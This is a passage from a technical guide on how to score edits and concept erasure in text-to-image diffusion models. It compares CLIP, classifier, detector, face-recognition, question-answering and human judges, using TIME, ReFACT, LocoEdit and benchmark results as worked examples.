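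The wording of the text also affects the score. If the evaluator scores images against the full prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", part of the similarity comes from the house, so the score falls whether an edit removes the style or the house. Basu and colleagues used full prompts when they chose which layers to edit for styles and objects, so this ambiguity can affect that choice as well as the final evaluation.

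### The choice between two texts

CLIP classification avoids the question of what counts as a low score. For an image generated from "a puppy", the evaluator computes one cosine with "a puppy" and another with "a green puppy", and assigns the image to the text with the higher cosine. Arad and colleagues write the resulting scores as simple counts:

Generality = share of images from positive prompts with cos(image, new text) > cos(image, old text)

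Specificity = share of images from negative prompts with cos(image, new text) < cos(image, old text)

Efficacy applies the first rule to the prompt that made the edit.

CLIP can also turn the two cosines into probabilities. It multiplies each by a number called the logit scale, which is 100 in the models that OpenAI released, and applies a softmax. With two texts, this simplifies to

p(new) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (cos_new − cos_old)))

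Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.27 with "a green puppy" and 0.26 with "a puppy". The difference of 0.01 becomes 1 after scaling, so the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The image still counts as a full success, as would an image with cosines of 0.261 and 0.260, where the probabilities are 52% and 48%, or one with 0.35 and 0.20, where the first probability is almost 100%.

The formula uses only the difference between the cosines, so an image with cosines of 0.12 and 0.11 also gets 73% to 27%, although it hardly resembles a puppy of any color. The choice therefore doesn't depend on how well the image fits either text, even though a poor fit to both would have revealed a ruined picture. Evaluators have already computed both cosines, so they can report them too, along with the share of images whose two cosines are nearly equal.

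### Results on TIMED and RoAD

Arad and colleagues used this procedure to test TIME and ReFACT on both datasets with Stable Diffusion 1.4. All values are percentages, and "unedited" is the baseline given the source wording.

| Dataset | Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | Unedited | 4.3 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| TIMED | Oracle | 97.0 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
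| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 |
| RoAD | Unedited | 1.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 |
| RoAD | Oracle | 98.1 | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 |

ReFACT scores higher than TIME in every column, but sometimes only slightly. On TIMED, it leads by 24 points in generality but only 3 in specificity, where the standard deviation across seeds is about 2 points for each method. Both methods also change many images they should leave alone. Compared with the unedited model, specificity falls by 16.5 points with ReFACT and by 19.7 with TIME.

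The large gap on RoAD is weaker evidence against TIME than it looks, because TIME was not designed for this kind of edit. It requires a source and a destination prompt that share words, which RoAD does not provide. For roles, Arad and colleagues rewrote the destination in the form "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". For appearances, such as an apple that should look like an avocado, they found no natural rewording and edited only the padding tokens that fill the rest of the prompt. They also tried two other adaptations on the validation entries. These had specificities of 94% and 96%, but generality of only 31% and 17%, compared with 42% for the version they kept.

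ReFACT's specificity is much better on RoAD than on TIMED, perhaps partly because CLIP's task is easier on RoAD. For a TIMED negative, CLIP has to distinguish "a wolf" from "a green wolf", and a slight green tint might be enough to make "a green wolf" the better match. For the RoAD entry on the Prince of Wales, it has to distinguish "The Queen" from "Prince William", and an edit has to change an image of the Queen a great deal before "Prince William" becomes the better match.

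### The same method under two judges

TIME has two sets of published scores on TIMED, because Orgad and colleagues had already evaluated it themselves. They used ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. Arad and colleagues used ViT-G/14, a much larger one trained by LAION, a group that publishes open datasets and models. The scores differ by five to eight points:

| Measure | Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-G/14 |
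|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Unedited | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| Efficacy | TIME | 88.1 | 83.2 |
| Efficacy | Change | +77.6 | +79.0 |
| Generality | Unedited | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Generality | TIME | 69.0 | 64.1 |
| Generality | Change | +56.7 | +57.9 |
| Specificity | Unedited | 90.1 | 95.7 |
| Specificity | TIME | 68.3 | 76.0 |
| Specificity | Change | −21.8 | −19.7 |

The whole difference can be attributed to the judge only if nothing else changed. Arad and colleagues don't state whether they used all 147 TIMED entries or the 104 that pass the oracle filter, but their totals suggest 104. They mention about 200 editing cases and more than 50,000 images. Together with the 90 test entries from RoAD, 104 TIMED entries would give 194 cases and, at 11 prompts and 25 seeds each, 53,350 images. All 147 would give 237 cases and about 65,000 images.

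The difference between 24 and 25 seeds should hardly matter. It is less certain that both papers used the same settings for TIME, because the appendices describe how it was adapted to RoAD but do not give its λ or its extra prompt wordings for TIMED. Both papers report an FID of 12.10 for TIME, which suggests either that the settings were the same or that the second paper copied the value from the first. The difference in scoring model probably explains most of the gap, but confirming this would require scoring the same images with both models.

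The unedited model's images are the best evidence for this explanation, because no editing setting can affect them. On those images too, ViT-G/14 matched the old text more often than ViT-B/32 did. The share of positive images it assigned to the new text was about 6 points lower, and the share of negative images it assigned to the old text was about 6 points higher. The smaller model may have been reacting to stray green in a lawn or background, or the larger one may miss faint versions of the attribute, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

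The scores from the two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-G/14, differ in roughly the same direction before and after the edit, so the models give similar estimates of the edit's effect. Generality rose by 56.7 points with one and 57.9 with the other. TIME covers 69% of the distance from baseline to oracle generality with ViT-B/32 and 66% with ViT-G/14. The change from the baseline therefore deserves more weight than the raw percentage.

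This also means that scores from different papers should not be ranked together. ReFACT's specificity of 79.2% is about 11 points higher than the 68.3% reported in the original TIME paper, but the advantage is only 3 points when the same judge scores both methods.

### Damage that the choice between two texts misses

CLIP classification always assigns an image to one of the two texts, even if the image shows neither. Orgad and colleagues encountered this problem when they fine-tuned the text encoder as an alternative to TIME. The fine-tuned models often produced incoherent, unrealistic images, yet one of them scored 73.9% for generality on the eight validation entries, higher than TIME's 67.8%.

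Its specificity was only 20.6%, so nobody would have chosen it on both scores. Other settings looked less alarming. The strongest regularization gave a generality of 47.5% and a specificity of 55.8%, which could pass for a mediocre edit. But random guessing would give 50% on both measures, and would beat five of the seven fine-tuned models by the harmonic mean that Orgad and colleagues used to combine the two scores. Scores near 50% on both measures are therefore a reason to look at the images themselves.

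Arad and colleagues saw something similar when they applied TIME to RoAD. Some of the edited model's images were no longer coherent. The two-way scores also fell, but a drop could mean either that TIME had failed to make the edit or that it had damaged the model. The rise in FID from 12.67 to 17.56 was better evidence of damage.

CLIP scoring can fail to detect a missing object, such as the couple that disappeared from in front of the Tower of Pisa after fine-tuning. Both candidate texts for that image would mention a couple, so its absence lowers both cosine similarities and may leave the choice between the texts unchanged, in which case the edit would still count as a success.

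Specificity has the same weakness. With CLIP classification, the score counts images that did not move past the halfway point toward the destination text, even if they changed in other ways. If an edit to "dog" turned a wolf into a fox, the image would probably still fit "a wolf" better than "a green wolf", and the evaluator would record it as unchanged. If an edit to the Prince of Wales turned the Queen into an unknown elderly woman, the image would still be closer to "The Queen" than to "Prince William".

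Arad and colleagues also saw a result of the third kind when they made many edits to one model in sequence. They had changed carnations into foxgloves, but after 20 edits the prompt produced other flowers. Efficacy fell in this case, so the CLIP-based score did reflect the problem. However, any of these flowers that looked more like a foxglove than a carnation would have counted as a success.

Adding candidate texts, such as roses, tulips and lilies for the carnation, helps with failures that the evaluator can predict. For unpredictable failures, a minimum similarity is more useful. The evaluator can set the threshold at the 5th percentile of cosines from the unedited model's images and set aside any edited image that falls below it for both texts. Neither method will detect a missing couple unless one of the texts describes only the couple.

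### Word order, attribute binding and negation

CLIP may not connect the right attribute to the right object. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words, and What to Do about It?* They gave models an image with two captions, one correct and the other with two words swapped, such as a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse. Guessing would be right half of the time. CLIP was right in 59% of cases when the swap concerned a relation between objects and in 62% when it concerned their attributes.

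For localized edits, this matters most in scenes with several objects. With the test prompt "a dog next to a white horse", attribute leakage could produce a white dog and a green horse instead of a green dog and a white horse. The captions for these two outcomes contain the same words, so a judge that mostly matches words to image content can barely distinguish the two images.

The TIMED and RoAD entries avoid such scenes, but the problem can still arise with a single object. An image of a brown dog on a green lawn contains a dog and something green, so CLIP may classify it as a green dog.

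Training can reduce the weakness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions as wrong answers and raised its accuracy to 81% on relations and 71% on attributes. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) suggests that the difficulty lies in how CLIP compares images with texts. It found that the image vector and the text vector each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine between them does not reflect it. A linear transformation of the text vectors recovers much of what is lost.

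Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Is CLIP Ideal? No. Can We Fix It? Yes!*, they prove that, in an idealized version of CLIP, no arrangement of image and text vectors compared by cosine can correctly represent basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation all at once. If the idealization is close enough to real models, a larger encoder of the same kind will make fewer mistakes but will not remove their cause. Evaluators can test a newer encoder's attribute binding with a few dozen images of green dogs beside white horses and white dogs beside green horses.

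Negated captions are a particular problem when scoring removal edits. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues found that models like CLIP often perform at about chance level on such captions. To test whether a dog has been removed, it is therefore safer to pair "a street with a dog" with a positive description of the expected replacement, such as "an empty street", than with "a street without a dog".

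### Counting and identity

CLIP is also unreliable at counting objects. Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it with a counting objective in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* because the original model often failed to match an image to the caption with the correct number of objects. This weakness has had little effect on the main results so far, since few edits aim to change the number of objects. Basu and colleagues wrote test captions about counts for their localization experiments but left them out because the unedited image model made too many counting errors.

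Counting matters more for side effects. An edit to "dog" could turn three dogs into two, or add a second tower to a skyline, and CLIP classification with "a dog" and "a green dog" would probably not detect either change. The evaluator needs an object detector or a person to count the objects.

Faces are difficult for a different reason, because a small visual change can greatly change the meaning. When "glasses" and "no glasses" are the only two choices, an image can count as a success even if ReFACT has changed the celebrity's face, as it sometimes did. Arad and colleagues tried editing other layers of the text encoder, which helped slightly or not at all. TIME scored far lower for generality but preserved facial features better, which the scores did not measure.

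Adding the celebrity's name to both texts would not solve this, because its effect would largely cancel out in the comparison. The evaluator has to check identity separately, against the paired image from the unedited model. CLIP's image vectors are poorly suited to that check because they are trained to match captions, which rarely describe facial details such as the shape of a nose.

### When the judge is related to the image model

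Stable Diffusion 1.x uses a CLIP text encoder, so scoring its images with CLIP can miss errors that both models share. If the image model's encoder assigns nearly the same vector to two descriptions, the model receives nearly the same input for both. If the scoring model has a similar encoder, it also gives them nearly the same vector, and its scores will not show that the image model failed to distinguish them.

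How closely a CLIP judge is related to the image model depends on which judge and image model are used. Arad and colleagues computed their similarity scores on ordinary captions with a ViT-L model, which Basu and colleagues name as the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. For efficacy, generality and specificity, the ReFACT experiments used ViT-G/14, which is less closely related to Stable Diffusion 1.4. ViT-G/14 would be a worse choice for Stable Diffusion XL, which Basu and colleagues note combines ViT-L with an open ViT-G encoder. DeepFloyd uses a T5 text encoder, so a CLIP judge is less closely related to it.

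CLIP scores may favor ReFACT over a method that produces equally good images by another route. ReFACT edits the text encoder, searching for a change that brings the vector of the edited prompt close to that of the target and away from those of other texts, including the old fact. It adjusts the vector at the end-of-text token, which is also the vector that CLIP compares with images. ReFACT is not trained directly on the test, because the final scoring uses a different CLIP model and only the finished images. The published experiments do not measure how large any such bias is.

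The CLIP model that scores the images must use its own unedited text encoder. If the evaluation code reuses the encoder from a model edited with ReFACT, the text "The Prince of Wales" will already have a vector close to that of "Prince William", and the score will partly reflect the edit to the encoder rather than what the image shows.

An evaluator can check whether the relation matters in a particular study by rescoring the saved images with a model from another family. If the percentages shift but the methods keep their order, as TIME's two sets of scores suggest they might, the comparison between methods is probably sound. If the order changes, the evaluator needs to look at the images on which the two models' results differ.

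## Scoring with classifiers, question-answering models and people

CLIP is weak at counting, recognizing faces and matching colors to objects, so evaluators use other methods to score some edits. A detector can count dogs, a face recognizer can compare two portraits, and a person can notice that the couple in front of the tower has disappeared. These methods also produce errors, which can be as large as the side effects an evaluator hopes to measure.

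### Classifiers and closed label sets

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score, even if the image shows nothing on the list.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark for concept erasure that relies on such classifiers. They collected photographs of 20 kinds of object, rendered each photograph in 60 artistic styles with a commercial image service, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. They also trained a classifier to recognize the styles and objects. Unlearning accuracy, their measure of removal, is the share of images from the target's prompts that the classifier does not assign to the target. Retain accuracy is the share of images from other prompts that it labels correctly.

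A ruined model can easily reach a high unlearning accuracy. If the classifier picked one of the 60 styles at random for every image, the score would be 98.3%. For style removal, UCE scored 98.4% and ESD, a fine-tuning method, scored 98.6%. Classifiers don't label damaged images at random, so these scores don't show that either model was ruined, but they don't rule it out. Retain accuracy is more informative. After style removal, the classifier identified the object correctly in 94% of ESD's images but only 48% of UCE's.

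The closed list can also make the labels misleading. After ESD had removed an object, the classifier usually labeled the new images "Sea" or "Trees", although they had no clear object, only textures that resembled waves and foliage. ESD had a relatively low unlearning accuracy when the object to remove was the sea, probably because the images still looked like waves. Similar images were therefore scored as failures for the sea, even though they counted as successes for most other objects.

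An evaluator can add a "none of these" label and train the classifier to assign it to damaged images, or set aside images whose top score is low. The second option is less reliable because classifiers can be very confident about images unlike any in their training data.

### From paintings to generated images

A classifier's accuracy on photographs or paintings may not carry over to generated images. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested a style classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. It correctly classified 85.4% of the test paintings but only 56.7% of the images from a version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that they had fine-tuned on WikiArt. Some of the drop may have occurred because the image model drew the requested style poorly, and the classifier's score cannot separate those cases from the classifier's own mistakes.

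With this classifier, an unedited model would already have an average unlearning accuracy of about 43%, so reporting its score is as necessary here as it is with CLIP.

Classification was much more accurate on UnlearnCanvas, at 98% for images from the fine-tuned model. But the styles in that dataset are unusually uniform, and the image model learned them during fine-tuning. A method that removes one of these styles may not remove Van Gogh's style as easily from a standard model, which learned it from many different images and captions.

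### Alternatives to the style label

Even an accurate classifier can only show that an image does not have the target's label. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared erased models with models trained without the target style in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. When prompted for Van Gogh, the models that had never seen his style drew a different one, with brown and blue colors and wavy backgrounds, consistently across several training runs. ESD and EDiff, another fine-tuning method, had unlearning accuracies of 100% and 98%, but their images looked quite different, either neutral in style or inconsistent from one image to the next.

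Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which compares the two models' probabilities for the same images. Write p₀ for the probabilities of the model trained without the style and p₁ for those of the erased model. Then

FADE = E₀[log(p₀(x)/p₁(x))] + E₁[log(p₁(x)/p₀(x))]

E₀ is an average over images x from the model trained without the style, and E₁ is an average over images from the erased model. Identical models score 0. Calculating these probabilities for diffusion models takes a lot of computation, so the method instead adds noise to each image and compares how accurately the two models predict the noise. In experiments on language and image models, many erasure methods left the model further from a model never trained on the erased content than it was before erasure.

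FADE suits edits meant to make a model behave as though it had never seen Van Gogh, where a neutral painting departs from the target. It is less suited to a localized edit that maps "in the style of Van Gogh" to "a painting", because it would penalize the neutral paintings that the edit is supposed to produce. FADE also requires a second model trained without the concept. Training one is feasible with a small fine-tuning set, but few evaluators could retrain Stable Diffusion from scratch.

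Comparing images with references is more practical. *TIIF-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models follow instructions, averages the similarities from two image encoders, CSD and DINOv3. For an edit that removes Van Gogh's style, the references could be real Van Gogh paintings and the unedited model's plain paintings. A successful edit should move images away from the first set and toward the second. A damaged image would probably be far from both sets, whereas a classifier would have to give it a label.

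### Detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The evaluator counts the boxes whose confidence is above some threshold.

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, adds a check on colors. According to *IRIS* (2025), a detector looks for the objects in the prompt, CLIP classifies their colors, and each image either passes or fails. Separating detection from color classification is useful for a prompt like "a dog next to a white horse". If CLIP receives only the part of the image inside the dog's bounding box, the horse's color has much less influence on how CLIP classifies the dog's color.

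However, *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval's detector often misses clearly visible objects, in real photographs as well as generated images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 (83.7%) correct. This was one model's audit of another, and because it covered only failures, it doesn't estimate how often GenEval passes an incorrect image.

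The problem has grown as image models have changed. GenEval's scores matched human judgments well when it was new but have since drifted far from them, according to the abstract of its successor, GenEval 2, in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*. An evaluator who validated a detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4 should validate it again before using it on a newer model.

When the detector misses a dog, the efficacy score falls if the edit should make dogs green but rises if it should remove them. Removal edits may also leave distorted dogs that a person would still recognize but a detector would not, which makes the error larger after the edit than before it. Lowering the confidence threshold catches more of the dogs the detector is unsure about, but also produces more false alarms. The evaluator should choose the threshold on human-labeled images before scoring the edited model, and use the same one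 for every method.

### Face recognizers

A face recognizer finds a face, turns it into a vector and compares that vector with the vectors of other faces. It is better suited than CLIP to scoring the edit that changes the Prince of Wales from Charles to William. The evaluator can compare each generated face with several photographs of both men and require a minimum similarity to William, so that an unknown man does not count as a success.

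For an edit that adds glasses to a celebrity, the evaluator can compare each face with the one in the paired image from the unedited model. Glasses, a new pose or a different expression can lower the similarity even if the person is the same, so the evaluator also needs an oracle comparison between the unedited model's images of the celebrity with and without glasses.

Similarity thresholds set on photographs are unreliable for generated portraits, especially paintings and cartoons. The recognizer may find no face in a profile or a crowd scene. Dropping these images from the calculation would hide the most severe failures, so the evaluator should report their number separately. High similarity is also weak evidence of image quality, because a recognizable face can appear on a body with three arms.

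### Models that answer questions

Vision-language models take an image and a question and produce an answer in words. *TIFA* (2023) was an early metric of this kind. It turns the prompt into several questions and scores the image by the share that a model answers correctly. VQAScore, which *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced, uses a single question and the model's probability of answering yes:

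VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'?")

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) found that this probability agrees with human ratings better than the CLIP score does. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between VQAScore and human ratings on the TIFA160 test set. Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.71, VQAScore is useful for comparing large groups of images but still makes many errors on single images.

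Agreement also depends on what people rated. *TIFA* asked its raters to judge whether the image matched the text and to disregard its quality. High agreement with such ratings is good evidence that a metric can recognize a green dog, but no evidence that it can detect visual defects, such as a fifth leg.

GenEval 2 breaks each prompt into small questions and, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), takes the answer probabilities from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. For "a dog next to a white horse" after the green-dog edit, the questions might cover the dog, its green color, the horse and its white color. If the probabilities are 0.95 for the first three and 0.05 for the horse's white color, their arithmetic mean is 0.73, which looks fair. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.46 and makes the failure much more obvious. The separate answers are more useful than either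 mean because they show that the horse has lost its color.

The wording of a question can influence the answer. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* notes that metrics based on generated questions tend to have a "yes-bias", in which the model favors yes whatever the image shows. If the only question is "Is the dog green?", this bias inflates measured efficacy. The evaluator can also ask "Is the dog brown?" and set aside images for which the model answers yes to both. "What color is the dog?" avoids suggesting a color, but it presupposes a dog, so the evaluator should first ask whether there is one.

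Measuring side effects requires questions that don't come from the prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) asks the same four yes/no questions about every image to detect visual styles that nobody requested. After a green-dog edit, an evaluator could similarly ask whether anything in each cat, wolf or kitchen image is an unusual green. For its main scores, the paper also has a second model, from a different family, answer the official judge's questions. This check takes little extra work and can find answers that depend on the choice of judge, though two models can still make the same mistake.

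The 2026 evidence supports using vision-language models as judges for some questions more than for others. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), correlations between a vision-language model's scores and people's scores ranged from 0.57 for the coherence of the content to 0.70 for relevance to the prompt, which was close to the agreement between people. For visual defects, the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. It was too lenient on unreadable text, glitches at boundaries and misaligned layouts. A localized edit can cause these kinds of defects, so people still need to look at the images even when a vision-language model gives them a good score.

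### What people rated in the LocoGen study

People can judge an image without a fixed list of labels, but they answer only the question researchers ask them. Basu and colleagues ran a human study of LocoGen, the 2024 method that locates layers by giving them a different prompt. Five people rated 132 pairs of images, 33 from each of four models: Stable Diffusion XL, OpenJourney and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The original image was on the left and the image from the swapped prompt was on the right.

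The headline result is that the raters confirmed a change in 92.58% of cases. They gave ratings from 1, for no change, to 5, for the greatest change, and the headline counts every rating above 1. The breakdown by attribute gives a more cautious picture. The last row combines the other three:

| Intended change | Ratings | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a style | 360 | 90.3% | 63.6% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
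| Change an object | 180 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Update a fact | 120 | 100% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| All | 660 | 92.6% | 74.2% | 53.2% | 29.1% |

If success means a rating of at least 4, the overall success rate falls from 93% to 53%, and the rate for styles falls to 38%. Neither threshold is wrong, but meeting the lower one means only that some of the style has gone, which is a much weaker claim than saying the style has gone.

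The raters knew which image was modified, and the question told them what change to look for. As described, the study included no control pairs, such as two images from the unedited model or a swap at a layer that LocoGen had not chosen. Without such controls, we don't know how often the raters would have given a 2 to an ordinary difference between images. The results also come from only 11 prompts, with three images per prompt for each model, so the 660 ratings are much weaker evidence than 660 independent tests would be.

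More important for side effects, the question covered only the intended change, not damage. A shapeless brown picture could earn a 5 for removing Van Gogh's style. For objects and facts, a 5 required a different object or person in the image, which offered some protection, but a new person with a ruined background would still qualify. The images also came from swapped prompts, so the study supports the choice of layers but does not test weight edits to those layers.

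### Using ratings to set a threshold

In the 2023 tracing experiments that led to DiffQuickFix, Basu and colleagues used a small number of human ratings to calibrate CLIP. For 10 prompts per attribute, people marked whether the image was faithful to its caption after the researchers restored a single layer. The researchers kept the layers that passed for all 10 prompts and computed each layer's average CLIP score. They used the lowest average as the threshold for that attribute and applied it to other captions (for example, 560 for style and 168 for objects).

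This procedure connects the CLIP score to a human judgment with little effort, but it uses only the layers that people accepted. For example, if three accepted layers averaged 0.29, 0.27 and 0.24, the threshold would be 0.24, and a rejected layer that averaged 0.25 would pass. A safer method would also use the rejected images and report how many fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The minimum is also sensitive to a single unusual layer, and 10 prompts are too few to show whether the threshold holds for other wordings.

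### Correcting a score for judge error

Human labels can also correct the final score. Two properties of the judge are needed. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of changed images that it correctly marks as changed. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of unchanged images that it wrongly marks as changed. If the true share of changed images is t, the judge will mark this share on average:

observed = s·t + f·(1 − t)

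Solving for t gives

t = (observed − f)/(s − f)

Suppose s is 0.95 and f is 0.10. If the judge finds green dogs in 70% of the images, the corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 71%, because missed dogs and false alarms nearly cancel out. If the same judge finds green wolves in 15% of the images, the corrected rate is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 6%. More than half of the apparent side effect comes from the judge's errors, and correcting for them would raise specificity on wolves from 85% to about 94%.

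Low rates are very sensitive to errors in f. If the estimate of 0.10 comes from 10 mistakes on 100 unchanged images, the true value plausibly lies between about 0.06 and 0.17. The corrected rate for wolves could then range from zero to about 0.10, while the rate for dogs would stay between 0.68 and 0.72. A negative result means the observed rate is below the assumed false-positive rate. The evaluator can report zero but should also check whether f was too high.

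If s and f are the same before and after the edit, the formula also corrects a change from the baseline. A rise from 0.15 to 0.70 is 55 percentage points as observed and 65 after correction, because the judge's errors shrink the difference. But the edit may change these rates. An edit that makes dogs pale green or blurred will lower the judge's sensitivity, so people need to label images from both the edited and unedited models. They also need to label both images that the judge accepted and images that it rejected, because an audit of the failures alone, like the one in *EPIC*, cannot provide either s or f.

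### A protocol for human checks

A modest human study can provide these labels and look for damage at the same time:

1. Draw images at random from every group of test prompts, and include some from the oracle. Add control pairs in which both images come from the unedited model with different seeds.
2. Show the edited and unedited images in random left-right order, without labels or file names that reveal the method.
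3. Ask about the intended change in each image separately, for example "What color is the dog?" or "How much does this resemble a Van Gogh?"
4. Ask about damage as well: "Is anything in the prompt missing, distorted or wrong in this image?" For pairs that should match, also ask what else differs. An edited image counts as a clean success only if it has the intended change and no new damage.
5. Have at least two people rate each image independently, and keep their separate answers.

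Raw agreement between raters can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two people each independently mark a random 90% of the wolf images as unchanged, they will agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The evaluator should report it separately for the intended change and for damage, since people may agree easily about green fur and much less about a distorted background.

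An intraclass correlation serves the same purpose for ratings on a scale. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which studies images that take figures of speech literally, had 12 people rate 30 images without knowing their origin. The correlation was 0.784 for a single rater and 0.978 for the average of all 12. A study that relies on one person per image should report the single-rater value, because the higher value applies only when all 12 people rate every image.

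## Testing paraphrases and compositions

A localized edit can change how a model responds to a phrase without changing how it draws the concept. If a model no longer draws a car for "a car" but still draws one for "an automobile", the edit has affected only the phrase. To check for this, an evaluator tests prompts that are progressively less like the source prompt and records where the edit stops working. The table lists the steps for an edit meant to remove cars.

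| Step | Example prompt | What it suggests if a car still appears |
|---|---|---|
| New template | "A car in the rain" | The edit depends on the exact sentence |
| Synonym or description | "An automobile" | The edit changed one word, and other words still lead to the same image |
| Subtype | "A taxi" | Names for particular kinds of car have associations that the edit did not reach |
| Broader category | "A vehicle" | The model still draws cars by default when the prompt does not name them |
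| Added attribute | "A red car" | The extra word moves the prompt out of the edit's range |
| Several objects | "A car next to a bicycle" | The edit weakens when the car is only part of the scene |

An edit can fail at one step and pass the next, so each step needs its own score. For scenes with several objects, the evaluator also has to check the other objects, such as a bicycle, because the edit may remove or recolor them.

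### New templates and synonyms

A new template is a weaker test of an edit when the added words come after the subject. CLIP's text encoder is one-way, so the last word of "The Prince of Wales" has the same vector whether or not "in the park" follows. ReFACT makes its change at that last word, so for the four RoAD positives that add a setting after this phrase, the edited layer receives the same input at "Wales" as it does for the source prompt. The edit can still fail later in the model, but words placed before the subject, as in "A painting of the Prince of Wales", test the edit more fully. In a model with a two-way text encoder, such as DeepFloyd, added words on either side of the subject can change its vector.

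An edit can still fail when a prompt adds words after the subject. When Arad and colleagues used TIME to change "a pedestal" to "a wooden pedestal", the change did not carry over to "a pedestal in the garden", but with ReFACT it did. The word "pedestal" has the same embedding in "a pedestal" and "a pedestal in the garden", so TIME gives it the same new key and value in both. TIME probably fails because of the tokens that follow, which also carry information about the pedestal and differ between the two prompts.

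ReFACT's published images include successes at several other steps. After an edit that made Canada's Prime Minister look like Beyoncé, prompts with the abbreviation "PM" also produced her. An edit to "a cat" extended to "kitten", and an edit to "apple" to the variety "Granny Smith". After an edit that made apples look like avocados, "An apple and a lemon" produced both fruits, so the edit had not spread to the lemon or removed it.

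These are selected examples without success rates, so they show that an edit can carry over to an abbreviation or a subtype, but not how often it does. ReFACT's 88% generality score on TIMED doesn't give that rate either, because it averages over moods, styles and subtypes.

Prompts that describe a concept without naming it are harder for an edit to cover. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tested five erasure methods, found that none fully eliminated a concept and that erased concepts often reappeared when prompts described them implicitly. It recommends erasing the model's representation of a concept instead of particular tokens.

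Some newer methods try to generalize across wordings by using many of them to make the edit. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write varied descriptions of each concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for a church, and trained the model on blends of their embeddings and on reference images. For the prompt "A futuristic plasma rifle", earlier methods that had removed "gun" using text alone still produced weapon-like shapes, while theirs did not. An evaluator who tests such a method needs the full list of wordings it used, because a wording used to make the edit, such as "church tower", can't test whether the edit generalizes to new ones.

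A test can also be too easy to reveal differences between methods. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) compares edits made from a single keyword with edits made from varied prompts. The keyword edits succeeded almost every time when erasing one object. The advantage of varied prompts became clear only when the researchers erased five objects from the same model.

Other researchers search automatically for inputs that bring an erased concept back, which tests resistance to deliberate attack more than generalization to ordinary language.

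### LocoEdit's generic prompts

Basu and colleagues tested what they call LocoEdit's robustness to generic prompts. They combined 80 everyday objects from MS-COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, with four places (beach, forest, city and house) to make 320 prompts. They then compared the mean CLIP score of the images before and after editing:

| Method | After style edits | After object edits |
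|---|---|---|
| No editing | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

The prompts describe ordinary objects in ordinary places and do not reword the edited concept, so they test for side effects rather than generalization to paraphrases. The results suggest that removing an artist's style with LocoEdit hardly changes how well the model draws everyday scenes.

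A mean over 80 objects can hide a large drop in the score for one of them. If an edit lowered the score by 4 points on all four prompts for dogs and changed nothing else, the mean would fall by 4/80, or 0.05, which is as much as it fell after LocoEdit's style edits. The drop of 0.64 after its object edits must involve more than one object, because even a score of zero for one typical object would lower the mean by only about 0.38. A table of scores per object would show which scores fell. The gap of 0.08 between the two methods after object edits is too small to interpret without a measure of variation between seeds.

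### How SEE builds and scores its prompts

The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) tests subtypes, attributes and scenes with two objects much more systematically. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) grouped the 79 MS-COCO objects other than "person" into 11 broad categories such as vehicle, animal and food. They gave each object three sizes (small, medium, large), three colors (red, green, blue) and three materials (wooden, rubber, metallic). Using none, one, two or all three attributes gives 1 + 9 + 27 + 27 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 prompts in total.

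The prompts form a tree. "Vehicle" is at the top, "car" and "bus" are below it, and "red car" is below "car". When an edit targets a concept, the erase set is that concept and everything below it, and the preserve set is everything else. Target accuracy is how often the judge finds the target concept in images from the erase set, so lower is better. Preserve accuracy is how often it finds the requested concept in images from the preserve set, so higher is better.

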